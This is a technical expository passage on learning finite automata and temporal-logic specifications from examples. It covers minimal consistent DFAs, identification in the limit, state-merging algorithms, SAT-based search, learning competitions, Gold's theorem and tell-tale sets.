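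The fifth label also made the learner less accurate. Over a long range of lengths, the even-length machine, which the new label refuted, mislabels only 17%. The machines with a tail mislabel a third, and the cycles of five mislabel 47% or 53%, depending on how they label length 0. A true label can rule out a nearly right hypothesis and leave the learner with a smallest consistent machine that makes many more errors.

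The tie arises because the relation "can share a state" need not be transitive when labels are missing. When every label is known, if u is equivalent to v and v to w, then u is equivalent to w. Here, length 5 can share a state with 0 or with 2, but 0 and 2 can't share one. *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines* (2021) notes the same failure of transitivity for machines whose behaviour is only partly specified. Without transitivity, the strings don't fall into fixed classes, so the learner has to choose a grouping. *Active Learning of Sequential Transducers with Side Information about the Domain* (2021) describes a learner for machines that translate strings. It proposes a smallest candidate to its teacher only after checking that no other candidate of the same size fits its observations.

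A unique smallest machine can also be wrong, as the even-length machine was. If the learner sees the labels for all lengths from 0 to 6, the only five-state machine consistent with them is the five-state cycle that rejects length 0, which is wrong on 47% of lengths. The label for length 7 rules it out, but the target then ties with another six-state machine, which accepts only lengths 2 and 4.

Length 8 is more useful than length 7, because with labels for lengths 0 to 6 and 8, the target is the only smallest consistent machine. No two of the lengths 0 to 5 can now share a state, so any consistent machine has at least six states. If it has exactly six, length 6 must share a state with an earlier length. It can't share with 2 or 4, which have the opposite label. It can't share with 1 or 3 either, because adding two letters to 6 gives 8, which is accepted, while adding two to 1 or 3 gives 3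 or 5, which are rejected. If it shared with 5, the machine would never leave that state and would reject 8. So it shares with 0, which gives the cycle of six, and the sample fixes the label of every state.

Lengths 5 and 6 are unusual here because no single continuation leads them to opposite labels in the sample, so they are not apart, yet they cannot share a state. Laumen and colleagues call such a pair *incompatible* and point out that incompatible states need not be apart. A learner that only looks for direct clashes between labels will therefore miss some of what the sample rules out.

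### Being right in the limit

Habermehl and Loulergue (2026), in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, point out that consistency is too weak a test of successful learning, because a machine that accepts exactly the positive examples would pass it. They instead use identification in the limit, a criterion Mark Gold introduced in 1967. The learner receives labelled strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. It outputs a hypothesis after each string and must at some point settle on a correct one for good.

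Suppose the lengths arrive in order from 0, and the learner always chooses a smallest consistent machine. Its first choice rejects everything. By length 4 it has chosen a three-state machine that accepts the even lengths from 2 upwards, which is also consistent with length 5. At length 6 it switches to the cycle of five, and at length 7 the target ties with the machine that accepts only 2 and 4. At length 8 it chooses the target, and no later label can change that choice. But the learner cannot tell that it has found the target, because at length 5 it also had a unique smallest machine that had just predicted a new label correctly.

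A *characteristic sample* for a learner and a target is a finite sample from which the learner returns the target, and continues to return it when given further correct examples. The lengths 0 to 6 and 8 are a characteristic sample for the smallest-DFA learner, because additional correct labels can rule out other machines but never the target, which remains the unique minimum. Since every string eventually appears, the learner eventually sees the whole characteristic sample and returns the target from then on.

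Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles (2021) explain in *Inferring Symbolic Automata* that without the requirement about additional examples, a teacher could encode the target machine in the choice of strings, and the learner would only have to decode it. They also show that a sample is characteristic only relative to a learner. Suppose a sample of strings over a and b labels the empty string and a as accepted, and b, bb and ba as rejected. It fits both the language of all strings without a b and the language containing only the empty string and a. It can still be characteristic for the first language if the learner returns the second only when aa is also labelled as rejected. The smallest-DFA learner does this, because the first language needs two states and the second needs three.

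### Why any order would do

*Constructing Deterministic Parity Automata from Positive and Negative Examples* (Bohn and Löding, 2024) describes a simple learner for machines that read infinite strings. It goes through all machines in order of size, with a fixed order among machines of the same size, and returns the first one that fits the sample. The same method works for DFAs.

There are finitely many machines of each size, so only finitely many come before the first one that computes the target. Each of these differs from the target on at least one string. A sample that contains one such string for each of them, correctly labelled, rules them all out. The learner then returns the target, and further correct examples don't change its answer, so the sample is characteristic. The proof needs rejected strings as well as accepted ones, because accepted strings alone can never rule out a machine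 that accepts everything.

In the one-letter case, a machine with n states is determined by which of the n states the last one leads back to and which states accept, so there are n × 2ⁿ such machines. That makes 258 machines with up to five states and another 384 with six. Only one of these 642 machines is consistent with the eight labels for lengths 0 to 6 and 8.

The proof requires only that finitely many machines come before the target, whatever their size. Suppose another learner takes all machines with up to ten states and tries the largest first, then does the same with those that have eleven to twenty states, and so on. Given the first sample of four labels, it would return a machine with ten states. But only 18,434 one-letter machines have up to ten states, so a finite sample again rules out all the wrong ones that come before the target. The learner would end up with a ten-state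 machine that computes the target exactly, made up of the cycle of six states with a useless tail of four in front. This learner also identifies every regular language in the limit.

Any fixed list works as long as it includes every regular language. The order of the list is the learner's inductive bias. It determines what the learner outputs before a characteristic sample arrives and how long that sample takes to arrive, but not whether the learner eventually succeeds. So the guarantee of eventual success is no reason to put small machines first.

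Gold proposed a stricter standard in 1978, and Colin de la Higuera later generalised it. The learner must run in polynomial time and always return a consistent machine, and each target must have a characteristic sample whose size is at most polynomial in the size of its smallest DFA. Leaving running time aside, the smallest-DFA learner meets the data requirement, and Fisman and colleagues show how to build the sample. They choose a string that leads to each state of the target and, for each pair of states, a continuation that tells them apart. The sample consists of all combinations of these strings and continuations, with and without one extra letter in between, together with their labels.

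The recipe works because its sample captures enough of the Myhill–Nerode equivalence to identify the target. The labels distinguish the strings that lead to different states, so a consistent machine needs at least as many states as the target. If it has exactly that many, the strings with an extra letter determine every transition, as length 6 did above. For the modulo-6 target, the recipe gives the lengths 0 to 9, two more than the learner needs.

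But learners that do not return the smallest machine can also meet the stricter standard. Fisman and colleagues describe one that groups strings that the sample does not distinguish. If it can't complete this construction, it returns the *prefix-tree automaton*, which accepts exactly the positive examples and is usually far from minimal. The standard uses the size of the smallest DFA to measure how much data a target may require, but the learner can return a larger one.

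### What it leaves open about a given sample

In practice, a learner has to choose a machine from a single sample. Fisman and colleagues note that a learner that meets even the stricter standard may fail on arbitrarily large samples if they do not contain a characteristic one. For example, suppose a sample for the modulo-6 target contains a million different lengths, none of them a multiple of 6. The even-length machine fits every label. If the sample has at least one accepted length and two different rejected ones, no other machine as small does, so the learner will return the even-length machine, just as it did after four examples.

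The guarantee also allows very bad behaviour on small samples. Suppose we change a learner that meets the stricter standard so that it returns the prefix-tree automaton whenever it has fewer than a million examples. The changed learner is useless to anyone with 10,000 examples, but it still meets the standard, because we can enlarge each characteristic sample to a million strings, and a million is a constant.

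A learner who knows a limit on the target's size can identify the target from finitely many labels. Two DFAs with m and n states either accept the same language or disagree on some string shorter than m × n, a result Moore sets as an exercise. If the alphabet has one letter and the target has at most six states, the labels of all strings of length 0 to 35 are therefore enough, and any consistent machine with at most six states accepts the same language as the target, whether or not it is the smallest. With two letters, there are about 69 billion strings shorter than 36, although a well-chosen sample can be much smaller. But the learner can't get the six-state limit from the sample, because a machine that agrees with every label so far and rejects all longer strings is always consistent and may be the target.

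Habermehl and Loulergue show that counting states can also fail to favour any one of several consistent machines. They study *symbolic automata*, which can read letters from a very large or infinite alphabet, such as the integers from 0 upwards. Each move covers a range of letters instead of a single one. Suppose the sample contains two strings of one number each, with 0 accepted and 100 rejected. The machine might accept only 0, everything from 0 to 49, or everything from 0 to 99. A single boundary between 0 and 100 can go in a hundred places, and a machine with two states can use any of them. This problem is rare with a small alphabet, because every letter usually appears in the sample.

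Their algorithm puts the boundary as high as the sample allows, so it would accept 0 to 99. The two examples don't support this choice over the alternatives. The algorithm still identifies the target in the limit, because its characteristic samples contain the number at which each new range begins. If the true boundary is at 50, the sample will include 50 as a rejected number, and the algorithm will put the boundary there. A learner that always put the boundary as low as possible would also succeed, but it would need a sample that includes 49 as an accepted number. Given only the two examples, the two learners give opposite answers for all 99 numbers between 0 and 100.

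Habermehl and Loulergue also compare their algorithm with the earlier one by Fisman and colleagues, on a sample of five strings. The empty string, the number 100 and the sequence 0, 0 are rejected, while the number 0 and the sequence 0, 99 are accepted. The earlier algorithm discards the example with 99 when it simplifies the sample, and the machine it then builds contradicts that example. It therefore returns the prefix-tree automaton, which accepts only the two accepted strings. The newer algorithm returns a machine that accepts every string consisting of one number from 0 to 99. Both algorithms provably identify all such targets in the limit. Habermehl and Loulergue think one could call the earlier one "only of theoretical interest", because a real sample is not guaranteed to contain a characteristic one.

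## Searching for small automata, and whether smaller ones predict better

A learner can always fit a sample with a prefix tree, which has one state for every prefix of a string in the sample. The tree is easy to build, but it is large and does not generalise. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes the usual next step as looking for the smallest consistent DFA, in the hope, inspired by Occam's razor, that a less complex machine will do better on other strings. This works only if the learner can find the smallest machine and that machine predicts better than the larger ones that are easier to find.

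### How hard the search is

Mark Gold and Dana Angluin each published a proof in 1978 that it is NP-hard to decide, given a sample and a number k, whether some DFA with at most k states fits the sample. We can quickly check a proposed DFA against the sample, so the problem is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for solving it would therefore give us one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

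Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, retell a short proof by Zhang that shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with graph colouring, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether K colours are enough to colour the points of a graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The proof gives each point and each line its own letter. The sample labels the empty string as accepted and every one-point string as rejected. For each line, it labels "first endpoint, line" as accepted and "second endpoint, line" as rejected. The two endpoints of a line therefore can't lead to the same state, but points without a line between them can. A consistent DFA with K + 1 states exists exactly when K colours are enough. For a triangle, which needs three colours, the smallest DFA has four states.

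This proof uses a large alphabet. For two letters, researchers long cited Gold's proof. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) points out that his proof is about Mealy machines, which attach the label to the last move instead of the last state. A Mealy machine needs one state to recognise the binary strings that end in 0, while a DFA needs two. Because of this difference, two later adaptations of Gold's proof to DFAs, one of them in a textbook, contained errors. Lingg and colleagues give counterexamples to both and a correct proof that the problem is NP-complete for two letters.

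The problem is still NP-complete even for the structured samples that Dumitru and colleagues consider, which contain all the prefixes of a single binary string, each with its label. An engineer would record such a sample by watching a machine run once, without being able to restart it.

Settling for a nearly smallest machine doesn't help in the worst case either. If the smallest consistent DFA has m states, Pitt and Warmuth proved in 1993 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one with at most mᶜ states, for any constant c, unless P = NP. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, measured the gap against the size of the sample. For a sample of n bits and any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish between two cases:

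- some DFA with n^ε states fits the sample;
- every DFA that fits has at least n^(1−ε) states.

With a million bits and ε = 0.1, these sizes are about 4 and 250,000. A prefix tree needs at most roughly n states, so no fast algorithm can guarantee much improvement on it.

Chalermsook and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time learner that has to output a DFA, even if it need not be the smallest, can guarantee low risk for every target DFA and every distribution unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Allowing other kinds of output might not help, since Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that predicting a DFA's labels can be as hard as breaking cryptosystems that are widely believed to be secure.

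These results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof. Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support. NP-hardness still holds because it comes from translating one problem into another, and whether P equals NP is still open.

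These results concern the worst possible samples. When the sample contains every string up to some length, an algorithm that Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin published in 1973 finds the smallest consistent DFA in polynomial time. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, for a target with n states, labels for all binary strings up to length 2n − 2 guarantee that the smallest consistent machine is the target. For six states, that means 2,047 strings, compared with 69 billion under the cruder limit in the previous section. For 64 states, it means all strings of up to 126 letters, which are far too many to list.

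### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Most practical learners start from the prefix tree and make it smaller by merging states. The best-known early method is RPNI, which Oncina and García published in 1992. Suppose the sample accepts ab and abb, and rejects the empty string and bbb. The tree then has seven states, and four of them have labels (○ for accept, × for reject):

| State | start | a | b | ab | bb | abb | bbb |
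|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | × | | | ○ | | ○ | × |

RPNI goes through the states in order of length, and alphabetically within each length. It tries to merge each state with those it has already kept. Merging two states can force further merges, because a DFA has only one next state for each letter. If a forced merge puts an accepted and a rejected string in the same state, RPNI undoes the whole attempt.

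1. It tries to merge a with the start. The letter a then leads from the start back to itself, so ab has to share a state with b, and abb with bb. No labels clash, so RPNI keeps the merge.
2. The state b now has the label "accept", so it can't merge with the start. RPNI keeps it as a second state.
3. The state bb also accepts, so it can't merge with the start either. If it merged with b, the next b would lead back to the same state, and bbb would be accepted. RPNI keeps bb as a third state.
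4. The state bbb rejects, and it merges with the start without a clash.

The result has three states, but two are enough if we put the start, b, bb and bbb in a rejecting state and a, ab and abb in an accepting one. RPNI missed this machine because its first merge was a mistake. No label in the sample conflicted with that merge, and RPNI never undid it. The mistake also changes predictions, since RPNI's machine rejects the string a and accepts the string b, while every two-state machine that fits the sample does the opposite.

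RPNI runs in polynomial time, and every regular language has a characteristic sample of polynomial size from which RPNI returns the smallest DFA (Löding, 2021, *Constructing deterministic ω-automata from examples by an extension of the RPNI algorithm*). This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because a given sample may not contain a characteristic one, and RPNI may then return a larger machine, as it did here.

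*Evidence-driven state merging* (EDSM), which Rodney Price developed for a competition in 1997, changes the order of the merges. As Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998) explain in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, a merge that causes no clash may still be wrong, because the sample may have no labels that would expose the error. EDSM therefore gives each possible merge one point for every label that agrees with another label it is checked against, and performs the merge with the most points.

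In the example, merging a with the start scores 0, because no two labelled states end up together. Merging b with the start also merges bb and bbb into it. The start and bbb are both labelled "reject", so this merge scores 1, and EDSM chooses it. The state a then can't merge with the start, because that would put ab and the empty string, which have different labels, in the same state. EDSM therefore keeps a as a second state. Finally, it merges ab and abb into a, which gives the two-state machine.

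Price roughly calculated how much evidence is enough. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong merge. Ten checks then miss a wrong merge about one time in a thousand. The common version of EDSM, which compares only a few candidate states at a time, makes at most 65 merges while building a machine with 64 states and two letters. If every merge passes ten checks, the chance that all of them are right is a little over 93%. EDSM does not measure the size of the final machine when it picks a merge. It can't guarantee the smallest machine, because even a merge with a high score can be wrong and EDSM never undoes a merge.

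### Exact search

To be sure of a minimum, one can translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a *SAT solver*, a program that finds values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a formula, or proves that none exist. Heule and Verwer, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, describe the translation as a colouring problem. The solver gives each state of the prefix tree one colour, which stands for a state of the DFA. An accepting state and a rejecting state can't have the same colour. If two states have the same colour, the states that follow them on the same letter must also share a colour.

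The search starts with a small number of colours and adds one whenever the solver proves there is no solution. The first number that works is the size of the smallest DFA. In the example, one colour fails because the sample contains both labels, and two colours succeed.

Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto (2016), in *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification*, extend this method to find all the smallest machines. The example has two, because the sample doesn't show where the machine goes when it reads an a in the accepting state. One machine returns to the start and accepts strings with an odd number of a's, while the other stays where it is and accepts strings with at least one a. They label aa differently, so exact search doesn't settle its label.

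Exact search is the only one of these methods guaranteed to find a smallest consistent automaton for every sample, but it is practical only for small machines. Dell'Erba and colleagues tested their tool on random binary samples, with a 20-minute limit for each. The faster of its two versions solved all the problems with 12-state targets, 76% of those with 14 states and 4% of those with 16.

The minimum also depends on whether the learner has to return a single machine. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (Meng, An and colleagues, 2025) lets it return several DFAs, which together accept a string only if each of them does. A single DFA needs 35 states to accept exactly the strings whose length is a multiple of 35, but a cycle of five states and a cycle of seven can do it with twelve in total. A learner that minimises the total number of states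 across several DFAs may therefore choose a different rule from one limited to a single DFA.

### The Abbadingo One competition

The Abbadingo One competition of 1997 tested how well learners predict. Lang and Pearlmutter generated random binary DFAs with about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states. For each one, they published a random sample of labelled strings and 1,800 unlabelled strings that were not in it. A problem counted as solved when someone labelled at least 99% of the unlabelled strings correctly. The server told entrants only whether they had reached 99%, so they couldn't improve their answers by trial and error.

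| States, roughly | Most data | Medium | Least data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,478, solved | 2,499, solved | 1,521, solved |
| 128 | 10,723, solved | 7,553, solved | 4,382, unsolved |
| 256 | 28,413, solved | 19,834, solved | 11,255, unsolved |
| 512 | 87,500, solved | 60,000, solved | 32,500, unsolved |

Entrants solved nine of the twelve problems, and EDSM was the first to solve the largest ones. EDSM worked either very well or not at all. Lang and colleagues later ran an early version on 100 new problems of each kind. On 512-state problems with 60,000 strings, its median error rate was about one in 2,300, but with 32,500 strings it did no better than chance.

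The sparse samples may still have contained enough information. A rough count of the possible machines gives a minimum of 5,862 labels to identify a DFA with 512 states, and the smallest sample for that size had more than five times as many. Hugues Juillé also solved the sparsest 64-state problem by adding a search over EDSM's first few merges, which suggests the difficulty there was finding the right machine.

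Lang and colleagues also report a more direct test of whether smaller machines predict better. They ran two versions of EDSM on 1,000 random problems, each with 2,000 strings and a target of about 64 states. One version solved 311 problems and the other 379. When they ran both on every problem and kept the smaller of the two machines, they solved 423. Median accuracy rose from 93.4% for the better version to 95.5%. They chose between the machines by size alone, so on these problems the smaller machine tended to predict better.

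I would expect this partly because a wrong merge puts false constraints on later merges, which probably leaves more states that can't merge, so a large result is a sign of a wrong merge. The targets also suited this choice, because the organisers labelled all the strings with a DFA that was small compared with the sample.

### When the smallest machine is the wrong goal

The later StaMinA competition used problems that look more like software. Its targets had about 50 states and between 2 and 50 letters, where a letter might stand for a function call. The organisers produced accepted strings by random walks through the target and rejected strings by randomly changing accepted ones. They again required 99% accuracy, but on 1,500 strings and with a score that balances the two labels. EDSM scored 52% on the hardest problems, where guessing scores 50%.

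Heule and Verwer won with a program that scored 95% on those problems. They argue that the usual preference for the smallest DFA doesn't suit software. In a real program, most states allow only a few of the possible events, and two states may allow entirely different ones. Merging such states makes the machine smaller and rarely contradicts a rejected string, because few strings in the sample test the merger. The merged machine then accepts many sequences of events that the program would never produce.

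Their program therefore favours merging states that accepted strings leave in similar ways, and it doesn't let a merge add new events to a state it has already settled. It uses a SAT solver only once these merges have made the problem small enough, so it can't guarantee the smallest DFA for the original sample. It also repeats the process with some randomness and combines the resulting machines by vote. On some problems, it found hundreds of good machines that all fell short of 99%, but the vote reached it. At first, a string needed half of the votes to be accepted, but requiring only 10% worked better.

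Size still played a role, since only the smaller machines voted. But the combined classifier was much larger than any of its members and predicted better. The contest doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Errors in the labels are another reason not to look for the smallest consistent DFA. A 2004 competition flipped 10% of the training labels at random, so a consistent machine had to reproduce the errors. Ulyantsev and colleagues instead look for a small machine that may disagree with the labels up to a fixed limit. Someone has to choose that limit, and raising it can make a smaller machine possible.

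### The smallest machine against slightly larger ones

There is little evidence on whether the smallest consistent DFA predicts better than slightly larger ones, and none of these competitions compares them directly. A good test would take many sparse samples, find consistent DFAs for each with the minimum number of states and with one, two or three more, and measure their accuracy on new strings.

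The closest comparison is in Pieters's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Testing The Performance Of Minimal Models Trained On Sparse Data*. He generated 96 random targets with three to ten states and drew 100 strings from each. He trained on 80% of the strings and tested on the rest, rotating which strings he held back. The smallest machines, found by a SAT solver, generally predicted better than those from EDSM, though several cases were tied and EDSM did better in two. This supports the preference for small machines, but the thesis compares two algorithms and does not report how much larger EDSM's machines were. EDSM's machines may have predicted worse because of bad merges rather than because they had more states.

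Pieters also shows that a machine can get a perfect test score without matching the target language. In another experiment, he used 100 targets with ten states and a one-letter alphabet. For 84 of them, the smallest machine got every held-back string right, but 11 of those 84 machines accepted a different language from the target.

Another thesis, *A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning* (Radu, 2025), shows that exact search doesn't always need less data than other methods. A learner that never returns more than one state until it has seen both accepted and rejected strings can't identify the language abc, abcabc and so on from the single accepted string abc. A learner that starts with this language as its guess, and changes it only when an example contradicts it, is right immediately. The example is artificial, but it shows that a learner with a suitable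 bias can need less data than one that looks for the smallest machine.

### Automata on infinite words

In the cases so far, a larger machine was usually a sign of failure. But when learning automata that read infinite words, a learner can return a much larger machine than necessary and still be exactly right. Engineers use these automata to check systems that are supposed to run forever, such as operating systems.

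An infinite word has no last letter, so acceptance can't depend on a final state. A *deterministic parity automaton* has a number on each move. In Löding's convention, it accepts a word if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The examples are words that eventually repeat one block forever, such as *a* followed by repeated *bab*, so each has a finite description.

When words are infinite, the Myhill–Nerode equivalence no longer determines the states. For example, whether aa occurs infinitely often in a word does not depend on any finite prefix, so all finite strings are equivalent for this language. But a one-state machine cannot recognise it. Such a machine treats the word that repeats ab forever and the word that repeats aab forever alike, because both use the letters a and b infinitely often, although only the second contains aa. The machine needs two states to track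 whether the last letter was a.

Löding describes an extension of RPNI to infinite words that runs in polynomial time but fails to learn some regular languages of infinite words, even in the limit. Bohn and Löding later found a polynomial-time learner that learns every such language in the limit. It first uses state merging to find several equivalence relations between finite strings, including some for the repeating part of a word. It uses these relations to assign numbers to the beginnings of the examples, then builds an automaton that agrees with the whole sample.

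Given enough examples, the learner returns either what the paper calls the *precise* automaton of the language or a smaller one that accepts the same words. The precise automaton is sometimes also the smallest, but for some languages it is exponentially larger. The extra size doesn't affect its predictions, since it still labels every infinite word correctly. The simple learner from the previous section, which tries all automata in order of size, finds a smallest one in the limit but takes exponential time.

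The polynomial-time learner succeeds because the language determines the precise automaton through equivalences that the learner can identify from a finite set of examples. A smallest automaton has no comparable description for infinite words, and finding one is NP-hard. Giving up minimality here allows a fast algorithm to be correct in the limit.

The trade-off may be a larger sample. Bohn and Löding can guarantee success only with a number of examples that is, in general, exponential in the size of the smallest automaton. The bound becomes polynomial for languages whose values on two measures of complexity stay below a fixed limit. When they published their result in 2024, nobody had found a learner that needs only polynomial time and polynomial data for every regular language of infinite words.

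## Learning from positive examples only

The learners in the last two sections saw both accepted and rejected strings, but in many applications only accepted ones are available. For example, engineers who want to prove that a system is safe first need a specification, a precise statement of what the system may do. Writing one by hand is slow and error-prone, so researchers have built programs that infer it from recordings of the system. Neider and Roy (2025) survey these programs in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* and point out that collecting recordings of bad behaviour from medical devices or self-driving cars can be dangerous. Engineers may therefore have only recordings of acceptable behaviour.

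### Specifications in temporal logic

Most specifications of this kind are formulas of *linear temporal logic* (LTL). A formula describes a *trace*, which is a sequence of steps, with a record of which events happen at each step. For a robot that picks up and delivers objects, the formula

F deliver

is true of a trace if the robot makes a delivery at some step. F stands for "finally". The formula

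G (pickup → F deliver)

is true if every pickup comes with a delivery at the same step or later. G stands for "globally", meaning at every step. The logic also has X for "at the next step" and U for "until". The size of a formula is the number of different formulas it contains, including itself. The second formula has size 5, because it contains "pickup", "deliver", "F deliver", the implication and the whole.

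When the sample contains both good and bad traces, Neider and Roy define the task as finding the smallest consistent formula. Without the size requirement, a learner could list the places where the good traces differ from the bad ones. But if all the traces are good, the smallest consistent formula is "true", which holds for every trace and so gives the engineer no information about the system. The smallest automaton is equally uninformative, since a single state that accepts every string fits any set of positive examples.

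### The strictest formula within a size bound

Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, solve this by preferring formulas that allow as few traces as possible. On its own, this preference leads to the opposite problem, because the strictest formula that fits allows only the recorded traces. They therefore also limit the formula's size to n. The learner must return a formula of size at most n that holds for every example, and no other such formula may allow a proper subset of the traces it allows. Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed the same idea for automata in 2018.

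For automata, the algorithm starts with the machine that accepts everything. It uses a SAT solver to find a machine within the size limit that accepts every example but only a proper subset of what the current machine accepts. It repeats this with each new machine until the solver proves that none exists. There can be several strictest machines, none stricter than the others, and the algorithm returns one of them.

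The answer depends on the limit. For example, suppose a device has one light, and every trace has at least one step. We have two recordings, one with one step and one with two, and the light is on throughout both.

| Limit | Strictest formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | any trace with the light on at the first step |
| 2 | G on | any trace with the light on at every step |
| 6 | (G on) and not (X X on) | only the two recordings |

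With a size limit of 2, "G on" is the strictest formula that fits, since the only others are "F on" and formulas equivalent to "on" or "true". The formula of size 6 adds that the light is not on at a third step. Because the light must be on at every step, this rules out a third step and leaves only the two recordings. If the real rule is that the light must never go out, a limit of 2 gives the right answer. A limit of 1 lets the light go out after the first step, and a limit of 6 forbids the device from running for three steps. The recordings fit all three formulas, so we can't use them to choose the limit.

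Roy and colleagues tested their method on 12 common LTL patterns, with 10,000 positive traces for each and a size limit of 10. To save time, they restricted the search, so it was no longer guaranteed to find a strictest formula. The better of their two algorithms found a formula at least as strict as the original for five of the patterns. These formulas may not match the originals, since a stricter formula forbids some traces that the original allows. They also ran the algorithms on recordings of a simulated drone. One formula they found means that the drone either always glides or never does, and another means that it never changes its yaw angle without also changing its roll angle. An engineer can read these and decide whether they are real requirements or accidents of the recordings.

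Another option is to ask someone for the missing labels. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, assume a user who can't write a formula but can judge whether a trace is acceptable. Their learner looks for a trace on which two candidate formulas disagree and asks the user to label it. In tests with a simulated user, it identified all 36 target formulas when it compared all the remaining candidates. With up to 5.1 million candidates, it needed an average of about six labels beyond the ten initial traces.

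This learner also searches only up to a size limit, and for most kinds of LTL formula some limit is necessary even with negative examples. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) gives the example "p happens eventually". If we label any finite set of finite traces according to this formula, "p happens within the first n steps" agrees with all the labels when n is at least the length of the longest trace. These rival formulas get longer as n grows, so a size limit rules out all but finitely many of them.

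### Gold's theorem

A learner might not need a limit if it only had to be right eventually. With labelled strings, a learner that tries all automata in a fixed order identifies every regular language in the limit. Mark Gold also considered a learner that sees only strings in the language, in any order and possibly with repeats, with each string appearing at some point. According to Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, he was partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak.

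Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every regular language in the limit from positive examples alone. The same is true of any collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a version of the proof that uses sets of integers instead of strings. We simplify it slightly here. Suppose the target is either the set of all integers or, for some integer i, the set of all integers from i upwards. Suppose also that some learner can identify each of these sets.

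1. We show the learner 0, 1, 2 and so on. At some point it must guess "from 0 upwards", because that would be the right answer if we continued forever.
2. As soon as it does, we show it −1 and then continue upwards from where we stopped. It must eventually guess "from −1 upwards", for the same reason.
3. We then show it −2, and keep going in the same way.

Every integer eventually appears, so the target is the set of all integers. But the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses, so it never settles on the right answer, which contradicts the assumption. The proof holds however much computing power the learner has and however it chooses its guesses. It also works for regular languages if we replace "from −k upwards" with "all strings of at most k letters" and repeat old strings while we wait for each guess.

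### Tell-tale sets

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Her condition requires every language L in the collection to have a *tell-tale set*. A tell-tale set is a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the collection contains T and is a proper subset of L. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) restates this condition.

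In the example with integers, "from i upwards" has the tell-tale set {i}, because every smaller set in the collection starts above i. The set of all integers has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member m, and "from m upwards" contains the whole finite set but not all integers. The collection is unlearnable because this one set lacks a tell-tale set.

When every language has a tell-tale set, a learner can go through a list of the languages and return the first one that contains the whole sample and whose tell-tale set has already appeared in the sample. Suppose it returned some wrong language L forever. L would contain every string in the target, so the target would be a proper subset of L. The target would also contain L's tell-tale set, and the tell-tale condition rules out such a subset.

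Some useful collections meet the condition. Lange and colleagues describe Angluin's *pattern languages*, where a pattern such as axbx matches any string made of the letter a, some non-empty string x, the letter b, and x again. A pattern can't be longer than a string it matches, so only finitely many patterns can match a given example, and the collection is learnable. If x may be empty, this argument fails, and Daniel Reidenbach proved that the resulting collection is not learnable for several alphabet sizes.

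The tell-tale condition is a reason for a learner to guess the smallest *language* that fits the examples, which may not have the smallest *description*. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example where the target is either the set of all strings or the set of strings with even length. A learner can identify the target by guessing the even-length strings until it sees a string of odd length. But a learner that prefers the smallest automaton starts with the set of all strings, which needs one state, while the even-length strings need two. If the target is the even-length strings, no positive example will contradict that guess. With labelled examples, one odd-length string labelled as outside the language would correct it.

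The same condition explains why a size limit helps. The earlier target, which accepts lengths with remainder 2 or 4 when divided by 6, needs six states. If the limit is six states and the learner has seen only lengths 2 and 4, the strictest machine accepts only those two lengths, so even the right limit doesn't prevent memorisation when there are too few examples. But once the learner has seen lengths 2, 4, 8, 10 and 16, every machine with at most six states that accepts all five also accepts every other length in the target. The target's machine is then the only strictest one, so the five lengths are a tell-tale set for the target among the languages of machines with at most six states.

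If the limit is 18 states, the strictest machine accepts only those five lengths. Further examples will correct this mistake too, because any limit leaves only finitely many languages, and the examples eventually rule out every language that lacks part of the target. The target is the smallest of those that remain. A learner that looks for the strictest machine therefore identifies the target in the limit if the target fits within the size limit. It may need more examples when the size limit is larger, and it cannot succeed if the size limit is too small. Without a size limit, no infinite regular language has a tell-tale set, since any finite set of its strings is itself a smaller regular language.

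### Producing new strings without knowing the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan study a learner that sees the same data but must output a string after each example. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the target language and has not yet appeared in the examples. It gets no feedback on its outputs. They call this *generation in the limit* and prove that it is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, including the collection of all infinite regular languages.

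For the integer sets in Gold's proof, a learner that only has to produce new members of the target set can output the largest number it has seen plus one. This is correct from the first example, whichever set is the target, even on the stream that prevents every learner from identifying the set.

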